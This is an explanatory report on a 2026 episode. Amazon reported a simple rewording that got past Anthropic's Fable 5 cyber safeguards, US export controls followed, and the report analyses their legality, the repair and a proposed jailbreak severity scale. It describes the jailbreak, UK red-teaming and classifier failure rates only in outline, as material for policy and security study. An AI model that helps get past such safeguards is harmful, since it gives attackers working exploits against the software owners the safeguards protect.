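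About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders needed the best tools available. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so their letter is strong evidence of what defenders stood to lose but weaker evidence of how serious this bypass was.

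The officials' case depended more on the capabilities of the model behind the safeguards than on Amazon's examples. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Jailbreaking a weaker model unlocks less dangerous capabilities. Anthropic itself had argued in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and it relied on new safeguards when it released Fable 5. After Amazon got past one of them with a simple change of wording, it was reasonable to ask how many more would fail, especially since the UK institute had already made progress towards a broader bypass.

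That is a good argument for urgent testing and perhaps a brief voluntary pause, but a weaker one for an order based on nationality. An American criminal could have used the same technique, and the ban covered trusted British or Canadian security researchers. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which approved users could already use without the cyber safeguards.

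The bypass probably set off the order, but it was not the only reason officials were ready to issue one. They had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over the access list. Albergotti reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He could not establish which group, or how it got in, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the controls.

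### Amazon's mixed interests

Amazon had already invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It supplies Anthropic with chips, sells access to Claude through its cloud service, and belongs to Project Glasswing. It also builds its own AI models, which compete with Claude.

A shutdown would help Amazon as a competitor of Anthropic but hurt it as an investor in the company, which had recently filed to sell shares to the public. As a cloud company, Amazon also had reason to fear a cheap hacking tool that attackers could use against its customers. Its only public explanation was that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

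Nothing published shows that Jassy wanted the government to ban the models, though some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". His remark to Bessent about every lab's models suggests a broader concern, but Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew how tense relations were between Anthropic and the administration.

Amazon's investment probably made the warning more believable to officials, because Amazon stood to lose money if they acted on it. Sacks described the source as a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted. But even if the source was right that a bypass existed, that didn't establish how much harm the bypass could do.

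### Why this was not ordinary disclosure

Security researchers have an established practice, called coordinated disclosure, for handling flaws in other people's software. The finder tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair, often around 90 days, before publishing. For example, if a researcher finds a message that crashes a bank's payment software, telling the bank first lets it fix the software before criminals learn of the message. A government agency may help to coordinate, but it does not normally order the bank to withdraw the software while the bank is still investigating the flaw.

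Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon went to Anthropic promptly, which would mean it followed the first step. Amazon also kept the technique private. But the government heard about the bypass within two days of the model's release, and Anthropic then had an afternoon to respond. The technique was public by Monday because defending the model had required explaining what Amazon had done.

There are fair reasons to set a deadline much shorter than 90 days for an AI model. Hundreds of millions of people could reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers, and anyone might think of a bypass this simple. Anthropic could also change the safeguards for every user at once, or switch the model off, whereas a software company has to wait for customers to install a patch.

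A shorter deadline makes it more important to agree on how bad the problem is. Software companies can rate a flaw on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but the AI industry had no equivalent for jailbreaks, as Anthropic noted when it later proposed one. The government had specialists who could have helped at CAISI, the testing centre in Lutnick's department. CAISI later examined Fable 5's original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. The detailed accounts of 11 and 12 June by Axios, Politico and Fortune do not mention CAISI.

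## How did export controls move from chips to AI models, and is that lawful?

In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick used a type of order that officials had previously issued to stop sales of computer chips to particular Chinese buyers. To apply it to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he had to treat an answer from a model on Anthropic's servers as something the company had shipped abroad. The Commerce Department has a fair legal argument for controlling the models' weights, but its own past guidance suggests that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is not an export.

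### Chips first

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to the processors used to train and run AI models (Forecast International, *Echoes of Export Control Past*, 2026). In January 2025, just before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip sales to many countries and added the weights of advanced models to the list of controlled items. Under Trump, the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. This was the only export rule written for AI models, so officials no longer had one to use when they wanted to control a model 13 months later.

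Trump's policy on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, changed direction within months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within earlier limits. By August Trump had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. BIS had presumed it would refuse such sales, but in January 2026 it switched to reviewing them case by case. By July 2026 the bureau had also added nobody to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from a Washington think tank that S&P Global (2026) reported.

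Anthropic openly opposed the sale of H200 chips to China, and at Davos in January 2026 Amodei compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Sacks and Nvidia argued that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The president had announced the decision himself, and Amodei attacked it only weeks before the Pentagon dispute came to a head. It is hard to say how much this added to officials' dislike of the company.

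### Warnings about Chinese copying

The labs also accused Chinese developers of distillation, in which a developer sends an existing model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that the Chinese lab DeepSeek was copying American models this way. The same month, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

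Anthropic can count suspicious accounts on its own service, so the scale of the activity is credible. Outsiders have more difficulty checking who ran the accounts or how much the copied answers improved anyone's model. The company also argued that the evidence supported tighter chip controls, because large-scale copying requires advanced chips.

That argument seems to have had little effect. In June, according to Just Security, former Trump administration AI adviser Dean Ball was still contrasting the administration's willingness to loosen chip controls with its treatment of Anthropic. Officials may have taken the copying itself more seriously. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the reported worry about a China-linked group using Mythos was partly that an adversary could distil the model. But Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter.

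### What the June letter required

The order combined several layers of law.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1), which covers "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used that power before, according to an export control expert cited in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story.
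2. The Export Administration Regulations contain the detailed rules. Lutnick cited § 744.22(b), which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.
3. The "is informed" letter put the requirement into effect immediately, without public consultation. Anthropic now needed an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", in the words quoted by News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking the order.
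4. The deemed-export rule extended the requirement to people inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

Chip companies had received such letters before. BIS sent them to Nvidia as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to stop sales to particular Chinese buyers that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick's letter covered nearly everyone in the world, rather than particular buyers.

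Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who read the letter before Bloomberg published it, called it "mostly a bunch of legalese" (Bullock (2026), in *BIS’s legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*). Lutnick stated the risk in the words of the regulation but did not explain what military intelligence use he feared, or why these two models were more dangerous than others.

### One question from San Francisco

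Suppose Ananya, an Indian citizen on a work visa, is an engineer at a software company in San Francisco. She asks Fable 5 why a payment page keeps crashing. A server running the model sends back a few paragraphs of text, but not the model's weights or code.

If letting Ananya use the model counts as releasing it to her, Anthropic has just exported Fable 5 to India, even though neither she nor the server has left the country. Without a licence, the company has broken the law. Her colleagues could ask the same question with different results:

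| Who asks | Where | Licence needed under the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Ananya, Indian citizen on a work visa | San Francisco | Yes, as a deemed export to India |
| American citizen | San Francisco | No |
| French citizen with a green card | San Francisco | No, because permanent residents are not "foreign persons" |
| Canadian citizen | Toronto | Yes, as an export to Canada |

An American working from London might also need a licence, because the letter covered any destination as well as any foreign person. Anthropic described the order more simply, as a ban on access by foreign nationals.

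Anthropic could not sort these people by citizenship, because an email address, a payment card and an approximate location do not reveal it. Blocking connections from abroad would have stopped the Canadian but not Ananya. Business customers made the problem worse, because a company's software may send its staff's questions to Claude, and Anthropic then sees only the company's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that even an automated agent passing along a foreign employee's request could count.

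Anthropic could not realistically check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people on a Friday evening. Each foreigner it let through might add to its criminal liability, so the safe course was to cut off everyone. Asking users for proof of nationality might work eventually, and HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect such information.

### Is using a model an export?

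Three days after the order, before the letter was public, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible" (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He thought export law fitted the weights best, because they are the technology itself and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Customers never get the weights, so a control on weights alone would have applied to some of Anthropic's foreign employees but would not have stopped Ananya from asking about her payment page.

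In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no source code or underlying technology. The opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) came out at the end of June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS added in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a "release", because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who also read the letter, called it "legally deeply flawed", partly because he saw no export for Commerce to restrict (*Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, 2026).

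Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power. The vote is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

Commerce's most promising reply uses Anthropic's own warnings about distillation. If a Chinese lab can reproduce much of a model by questioning it, letting people ask questions arguably does release the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts this argument and compares it with how export rules treat ordinary software. Those rules distinguish source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, the version a computer runs. Giving a foreigner in the United States object code is not a deemed export, even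 though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

The comparison is imperfect because a rival lab needs only a good imitation of Claude, and making one may be easier than recovering source code. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so while the risk could justify a limit on suspicious bulk use, it has almost nothing to do with one engineer asking about a crash.

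Rozenshtein also considered whether the model's answers could count as the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, so working attack code might qualify. This reading fits officials' fears much better, and it avoids the question of release because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick had required a licence for the models themselves. He named no controlled item that their answers would help someone build, and his order applied equally to attack code and advice about payment pages.

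### A rule about foreign spies, applied to everyone

Even if using the model counts as an export, the regulation Lutnick chose doesn't fit well. It deals with military intelligence in a short list of countries, but he used it to impose a worldwide licence requirement that covers a Canadian law firm as well as a Russian spy agency. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement on that basis.

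Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House also questioned the procedure in an 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked who had tested the model and whether rival models had gone through the same tests.

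Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed at a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order. He said no review was necessary because an "is informed" letter does not need the sign-off that a licence application does. That is a reasonable defence under the regulations, but it doesn't address the separate steps in section 4817. Asked about Amazon, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. It is unclear from his answers, as S&P Global reported them, whether CAISI had examined the bypass before the letter went out.

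### Published technology and free speech

Export rules generally do not cover technology or software that is already public. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this exception, § 734.7, a "plausible out" for Anthropic, because so many people could use Fable 5. The government could answer that Anthropic published a service but kept the model secret, which is true of the weights. But if using Fable 5 does not make the model public, it is hard for Commerce to argue that the same use releases the model to Ananya. This problem does not arise with Mythos 5, because only approved organisations ever had it.

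The exception also makes export law tougher on a model that a company keeps on its own servers than on one whose weights anyone can download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer can no longer control weights once it has published them.

The First Amendment argument is less developed. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. It is uncertain whether that protection extends to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no human wrote. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open but argues that any system for licensing weights should include free speech protections anyway. Such protections matter because a licence requirement stops speech in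 advance, whereas most laws punish it afterwards.

Fable's answers are easier to describe as speech than its weights are, and readers have a constitutional interest in receiving information. Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada that lost access to Fable 5, made a related argument when it sued the government on 23 June. It claimed that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which a 1988 amendment shields from economic sanctions. But the amendment limits a different statute from the one Lutnick used, which weakens the claim.

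Anthropic could instead have claimed retaliation, as it did against the Pentagon, but this claim would have been harder to prove than the one Judge Lin later upheld. Hegseth did celebrate the order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. But Hegseth did not sign the letter, and this time officials had a specific security report when they acted.

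### The case for the government

Congress wrote export law to keep dangerous capabilities away from foreign adversaries. A Chinese or Russian intelligence officer who can get a working attack by asking Mythos for one doesn't need the model's weights. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, argues that controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern (Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*). BIS wrote its opinions about cloud software years before any such software could break into a computer on request, and an agency may change its position when the technology changes.

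The order's breadth also has a practical defence, which its critics tend to overlook. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, let alone which worked for foreign spy agencies. An intelligence officer in Moscow can route his connection through Toronto and sign up under a Canadian name. An order covering only military intelligence services would have been lawful, but Anthropic could not have carried it out.

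These are good reasons for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, and perhaps for a judge to tolerate an emergency order lasting a few days. They are weaker evidence that existing regulations allowed the order. BIS left its three opinions in place while acting against them, and a company cannot plan around guidance that officials abandon in a private letter. Based on the published arguments, the order was probably lawful as applied to Anthropic employees who handle the weights, but probably unlawful as applied to ordinary customers.

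A court may never decide whether the controls were lawful, because Commerce lifted them a week after Legion sued, which let the government argue that there was nothing left to rule on. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Challengers therefore have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and can't just argue that its decision was unreasonable. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing.

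Without a ruling, officials can still threaten to impose the same kind of restrictions again. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump’s Anthropic Restrictions May Be Illegal* (2026), warned that an unchallenged order could encourage Commerce to restrict ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in the same way. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Trump's June order. In October, Emil Michael told The Information that export controls could rein in AI labs (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

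### Allies and foreign staff

In early June, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations. The EU lost that access within days, Chatham House reports. When Commerce first eased the restrictions on 26 June, it approved only American organisations. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

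In a national security memorandum of 5 June, Trump directed agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security pointed out that a week later his administration made Anthropic disable a system that allied governments were using to find vulnerabilities in their own networks. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models, though Chatham House expected this to deepen fears among excluded countries.

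The order applied to foreign employees wherever they worked. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw that worried officials. He also thought American labs would struggle to recruit abroad if such orders became common. Commerce evidently saw the immediate problem, because its letter of 26 June exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place for another four days.

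### Promoting AI exports while blocking them

Trump created the American AI exports programme in July 2025 to package chips, models and software for foreign buyers. Companies chosen for it get faster export licences, easier access to federal credit and diplomatic help winning contracts. Applications were due on 30 June 2026, so companies were deciding whether to apply while Fable 5 was offline. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Ball concluded that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers". A White House spokesman replied that the administration was balancing innovation with national security. Joseph Hoefer, who advises AI companies at a lobbying firm, thought the order might be a one-off and saw no reason for other companies to give up the programme's benefits.

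Foreign customers also have alternatives. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave buyers more reason to adopt Chinese models with downloadable weights, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). The US government cannot order those models switched off. Published accounts give no count of customers who left because of the order, and three weeks without one model may not have led many to switch. Buyers choosing a system to use for ten years have more reason to worry about losing access.

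Ball called the order "baffling" because the administration was easing chip sales to China while denying Anthropic's models to close allies. Officials could answer that the two products carry different risks. Using chips to build a dangerous model takes months, while Mythos could find flaws in a hospital's software the day someone gets access to it. Licensing also suits chips better. BIS can examine a shipment to a named Chinese buyer and set conditions, but nobody can review a separate application for each of Fable's users.

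That explains why the same type of order had such different effects, but it does not make the two policies consistent. If the danger is that China's intelligence services will get a model as capable as Mythos, they could get one from a Chinese lab that trains it on H200s.

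## What did Anthropic promise in order to get its models back?

Anthropic got its models back after 18 days by blocking the technique Amazon had reported and promising to work more closely with the government on future releases. Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June but kept the power to reimpose them. Anthropic was already doing much of what it promised. Its clearest concession was a stricter filter against behaviour it still considered low-risk.

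### Two weeks of talks

PBS reported that Anthropic and the administration were talking again by the weekend after the shutdown. During the talks, a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had brought on the controls. The company's technical experts met officials the following week, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, but Anthropic still disputed how serious Amazon's finding was. As on 12 June, the two sides had no agreed way to measure how much the bypass helped an attacker.

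Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026), which summarises a Politico story, says that by 18 June the negotiators were trying to write benchmarks for how far a user had got past the safeguards, what capabilities this exposed and what the consequences would be. Officials would use the results to help decide when to step in.

President Trump spoke more warmly of Anthropic than his officials did. In an interview posted on 19 June, he said he did not see the company as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

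Anthropic also changed its negotiator. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Dario Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks said this reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns, though it was unclear what that would take.

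### The two letters

Lutnick's first letter, dated 26 June, restored only Mythos 5. Anthropic could supply it without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Earlier in the month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos.

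Officials first released the version without the cyber safeguards. They could check a list of named users for that version, whereas the safety of Fable 5 depended on the classifiers that Amazon had just got past.

In the letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. He kept the power to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" for both models if circumstances changed. He could also alter the list of approved organisations "at any time".

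The second letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick set out three commitments that Anthropic had made, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports from a copy seen by Reuters:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

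Anthropic's promise to cooperate on protocols covered two existing models on 26 June, and by 30 June it had expanded to include models the company had not yet built.

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, quotes the letter's final paragraph, which allows Commerce to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances change "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are secret.

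That gives officials a lot of discretion. Every frontier model has weaknesses its developer has not found, so the next time an outsider discovers a jailbreak, Commerce could say that Anthropic had failed to detect a risk "proactively". Anthropic did not mention the reserved power when it announced the models' return.

The government also kept some informal influence over Mythos 5. On the day the licence requirement ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials on extending access to more Project Glasswing members in the US and abroad.

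### The repair

A safety classifier has to sort requests that range from harmless, such as asking why a program crashes, to harmful, such as asking for a chain of exploits against a bank. A request to search a program for security flaws falls in between, because it could come from the program's owner or from an attacker. If Anthropic blocked only requests that looked clearly harmful, the classifier's mistakes would let some dangerous ones through. The company therefore also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

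Anthropic says Amazon's technique got into the margin but no further. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Fable 5 may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it is no guide to how Fable 5 would handle a different technique. Even a small failure rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. At a 1% failure rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic's best reply is that the responses that slip through are of little use, and that it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

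The new classifier helped Anthropic reassure officials, but it inconveniences programmers because it flags harmless requests more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Anthropic's warning that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to the weaker Opus 4.8. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Soon after the models returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers are supposed to block. The list describes debugging and the repair of known flaws as "benign" work that the classifiers should allow, although the new one blocks more of it.

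Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led its head to restrict the model. But the phrase is not a measurement, and the public heard it from the company under review. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports, citing Anthropic's safety documentation, that Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours. Within days, the institute had extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Fable 5 could well have had the best defences of any model and still have been vulnerable to experts who had a few days to work on it.

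### What was new in the four commitments

Alongside the repair, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government. It said they combined existing work with new proposals but did not say which parts were new, though its earlier dealings with officials give a fairly good idea.

| Commitment | Already in practice | New or expanded |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Federal testing under the 2024 agreement; government attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Earlier and wider access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security; Anthropic staff to work beside the testers |
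| Fast sharing of information about safeguards | A 2023 pledge to "work toward" sharing such information; briefings on Mythos | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks; new safeguards for officials to test; threat reports before publication; a place in the vulnerability clearinghouse set up by Trump's June order |
| Resources for joint research | Research collaboration under the 2024 agreement | Dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research |
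| A common industry standard | Public support for transparency rules | Tests and tools that the government can use on other labs' models |

Anthropic's promise to report jailbreaks promptly is probably the most important addition. In June, officials heard about the bypass from Amazon, and under the new arrangement they should hear about the next one from Anthropic. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant", which is what it and the government had disagreed about.

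Lutnick's three conditions partly overlap with this list. Reporting malicious activity is part of sharing information, and work on protocols covers much of the testing and the common standard. The reported conditions don't include research teams or computing power, so those look like Anthropic's own offers. The company also promised a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and opened a programme for potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site where security researchers report flaws. Both would help it detect risks proactively, but it presented them as its own plans.

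### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic drafted its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, taking feedback from the government. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the results:

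- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little skill and effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique or think of it.

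A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however simple or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level if they think the score understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in logging software that many companies use. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that does the same today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

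Nobody had this scale during the calls of 12 June, but the published facts suggest how each side might have used it.

| Criterion | Known facts | Anthropic's likely score | Officials' likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration | Zero | High, if the technique could expose more of Mythos's abilities |
| Breadth | One kind of request exposed flaws in at least four programs | Low | Medium or high, because the request could work on other code |
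| Ease of weaponization | The wording was simple, but making test scripts took several manual steps | Low or medium | High |
| Discoverability | Amazon kept the technique private; it was public three days later | High by 15 June | High throughout |

Discoverability would have been hard to score on the Friday. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero, while one so obvious that it "might as well be public" gets the maximum score. Asking a model to fix some code seems closer to the obvious kind.

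Capability gain matters most, because Anthropic's score of zero would make the finding CJS-0 regardless of the other three rows. The published evidence favours Anthropic's score, so officials would have had to show that the technique unlocked something weaker models could not do. If they could not show that, they could still have used the right to raise the level, but this would have reopened the dispute.

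The scale does explain one apparent inconsistency. CNAS reports that in April the British institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, yet Commerce did not restrict that model. A universal jailbreak scores very high for breadth, but officials believed GPT-5.5 was much worse at hacking than Mythos, so they would have scored the capability gain lower.

CNAS proposed a different scale, based on how widely a jailbreak works, whether it survives long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people could reproduce it. It also wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models and assess the severity themselves. This seems a better way to decide whether to restrict a model. Anthropic's criteria are sensible, but neither a company whose product is at stake nor an investor that also sells competing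 models should decide the final score.

### Were the promises voluntary?

Anthropic's promises to lend the government computing power and tell it about jailbreaks were voluntary in the narrow legal sense that no statute required them. But the company made them while its best models were offline under an order that carried criminal penalties. Bove pointed out that the risk of officials switching off its models could also affect its planned sale of shares. Even Trump referred to "tremendous liability" when explaining why Amodei had responded "very quickly".

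Spencer Fane concluded that such orders make the administration's voluntary framework "coercive in practice". Lutnick's own wording also suggests this. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", four weeks after Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory preclearance of AI models.

The pressure probably mattered more for some promises than for others. Without it, Anthropic would almost certainly have kept giving the government early access, as it had since 2024, and it said it wanted "strong regulation" to hold every lab to the same rules. But it would have been very unlikely to add the new classifier, which interrupts customers' debugging to stop something that weaker models would do anyway. It might also have agreed to discuss standards for future models, but probably not on terms that let officials withdraw its current ones if they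 were dissatisfied.

Promises made under threat can still improve security, but they are poor evidence of trust, because officials cannot easily tell whether the company would have reported a problem without the threat. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

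### What had come of it by December

By early December Commerce had not reimposed the licence requirement, which suggests officials were satisfied with Anthropic's conduct, or at least not dissatisfied enough to repeat the shutdown. Outsiders have little other evidence to judge by, because early access, warnings about jailbreaks and joint research all happen largely in private.

The promise to make jailbreaks easier to report is more visible. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and colleagues, finds that Anthropic and OpenAI are the only frontier developers that offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of these companies. He and his co-authors write that even with FAR.AI's contacts, labs dispute the severity of what it finds, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee to act.

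The severity scale has moved from one company's draft to an industry proposal. On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on the one for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the system as grading capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to three of Anthropic's four criteria. It is still unclear whether officials would use such a rating before restricting another model. In August the White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier models but chose not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

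## Is government testing before release still voluntary?

In 2026 no federal law required AI labs to show the government a model before releasing it, and officials called their arrangements with the labs voluntary. The labs seem to have been willing to let the government test their models, but they had much less say over when they could release a model afterwards and who could have it first. Most of the industry could not read the rules.

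### The May agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

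Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what the model can do without them, which matters if someone later gets past the safeguards or steals the weights. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part.

CAISI gained no power to stop a release. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) noted that officials were not blocking models, though their reviews could affect how and when a model came out. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. The three new signatories had seen what the Pentagon did to Anthropic, which may have made them more eager to cooperate, but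 no published account describes a threat.

### From 90 days to 30

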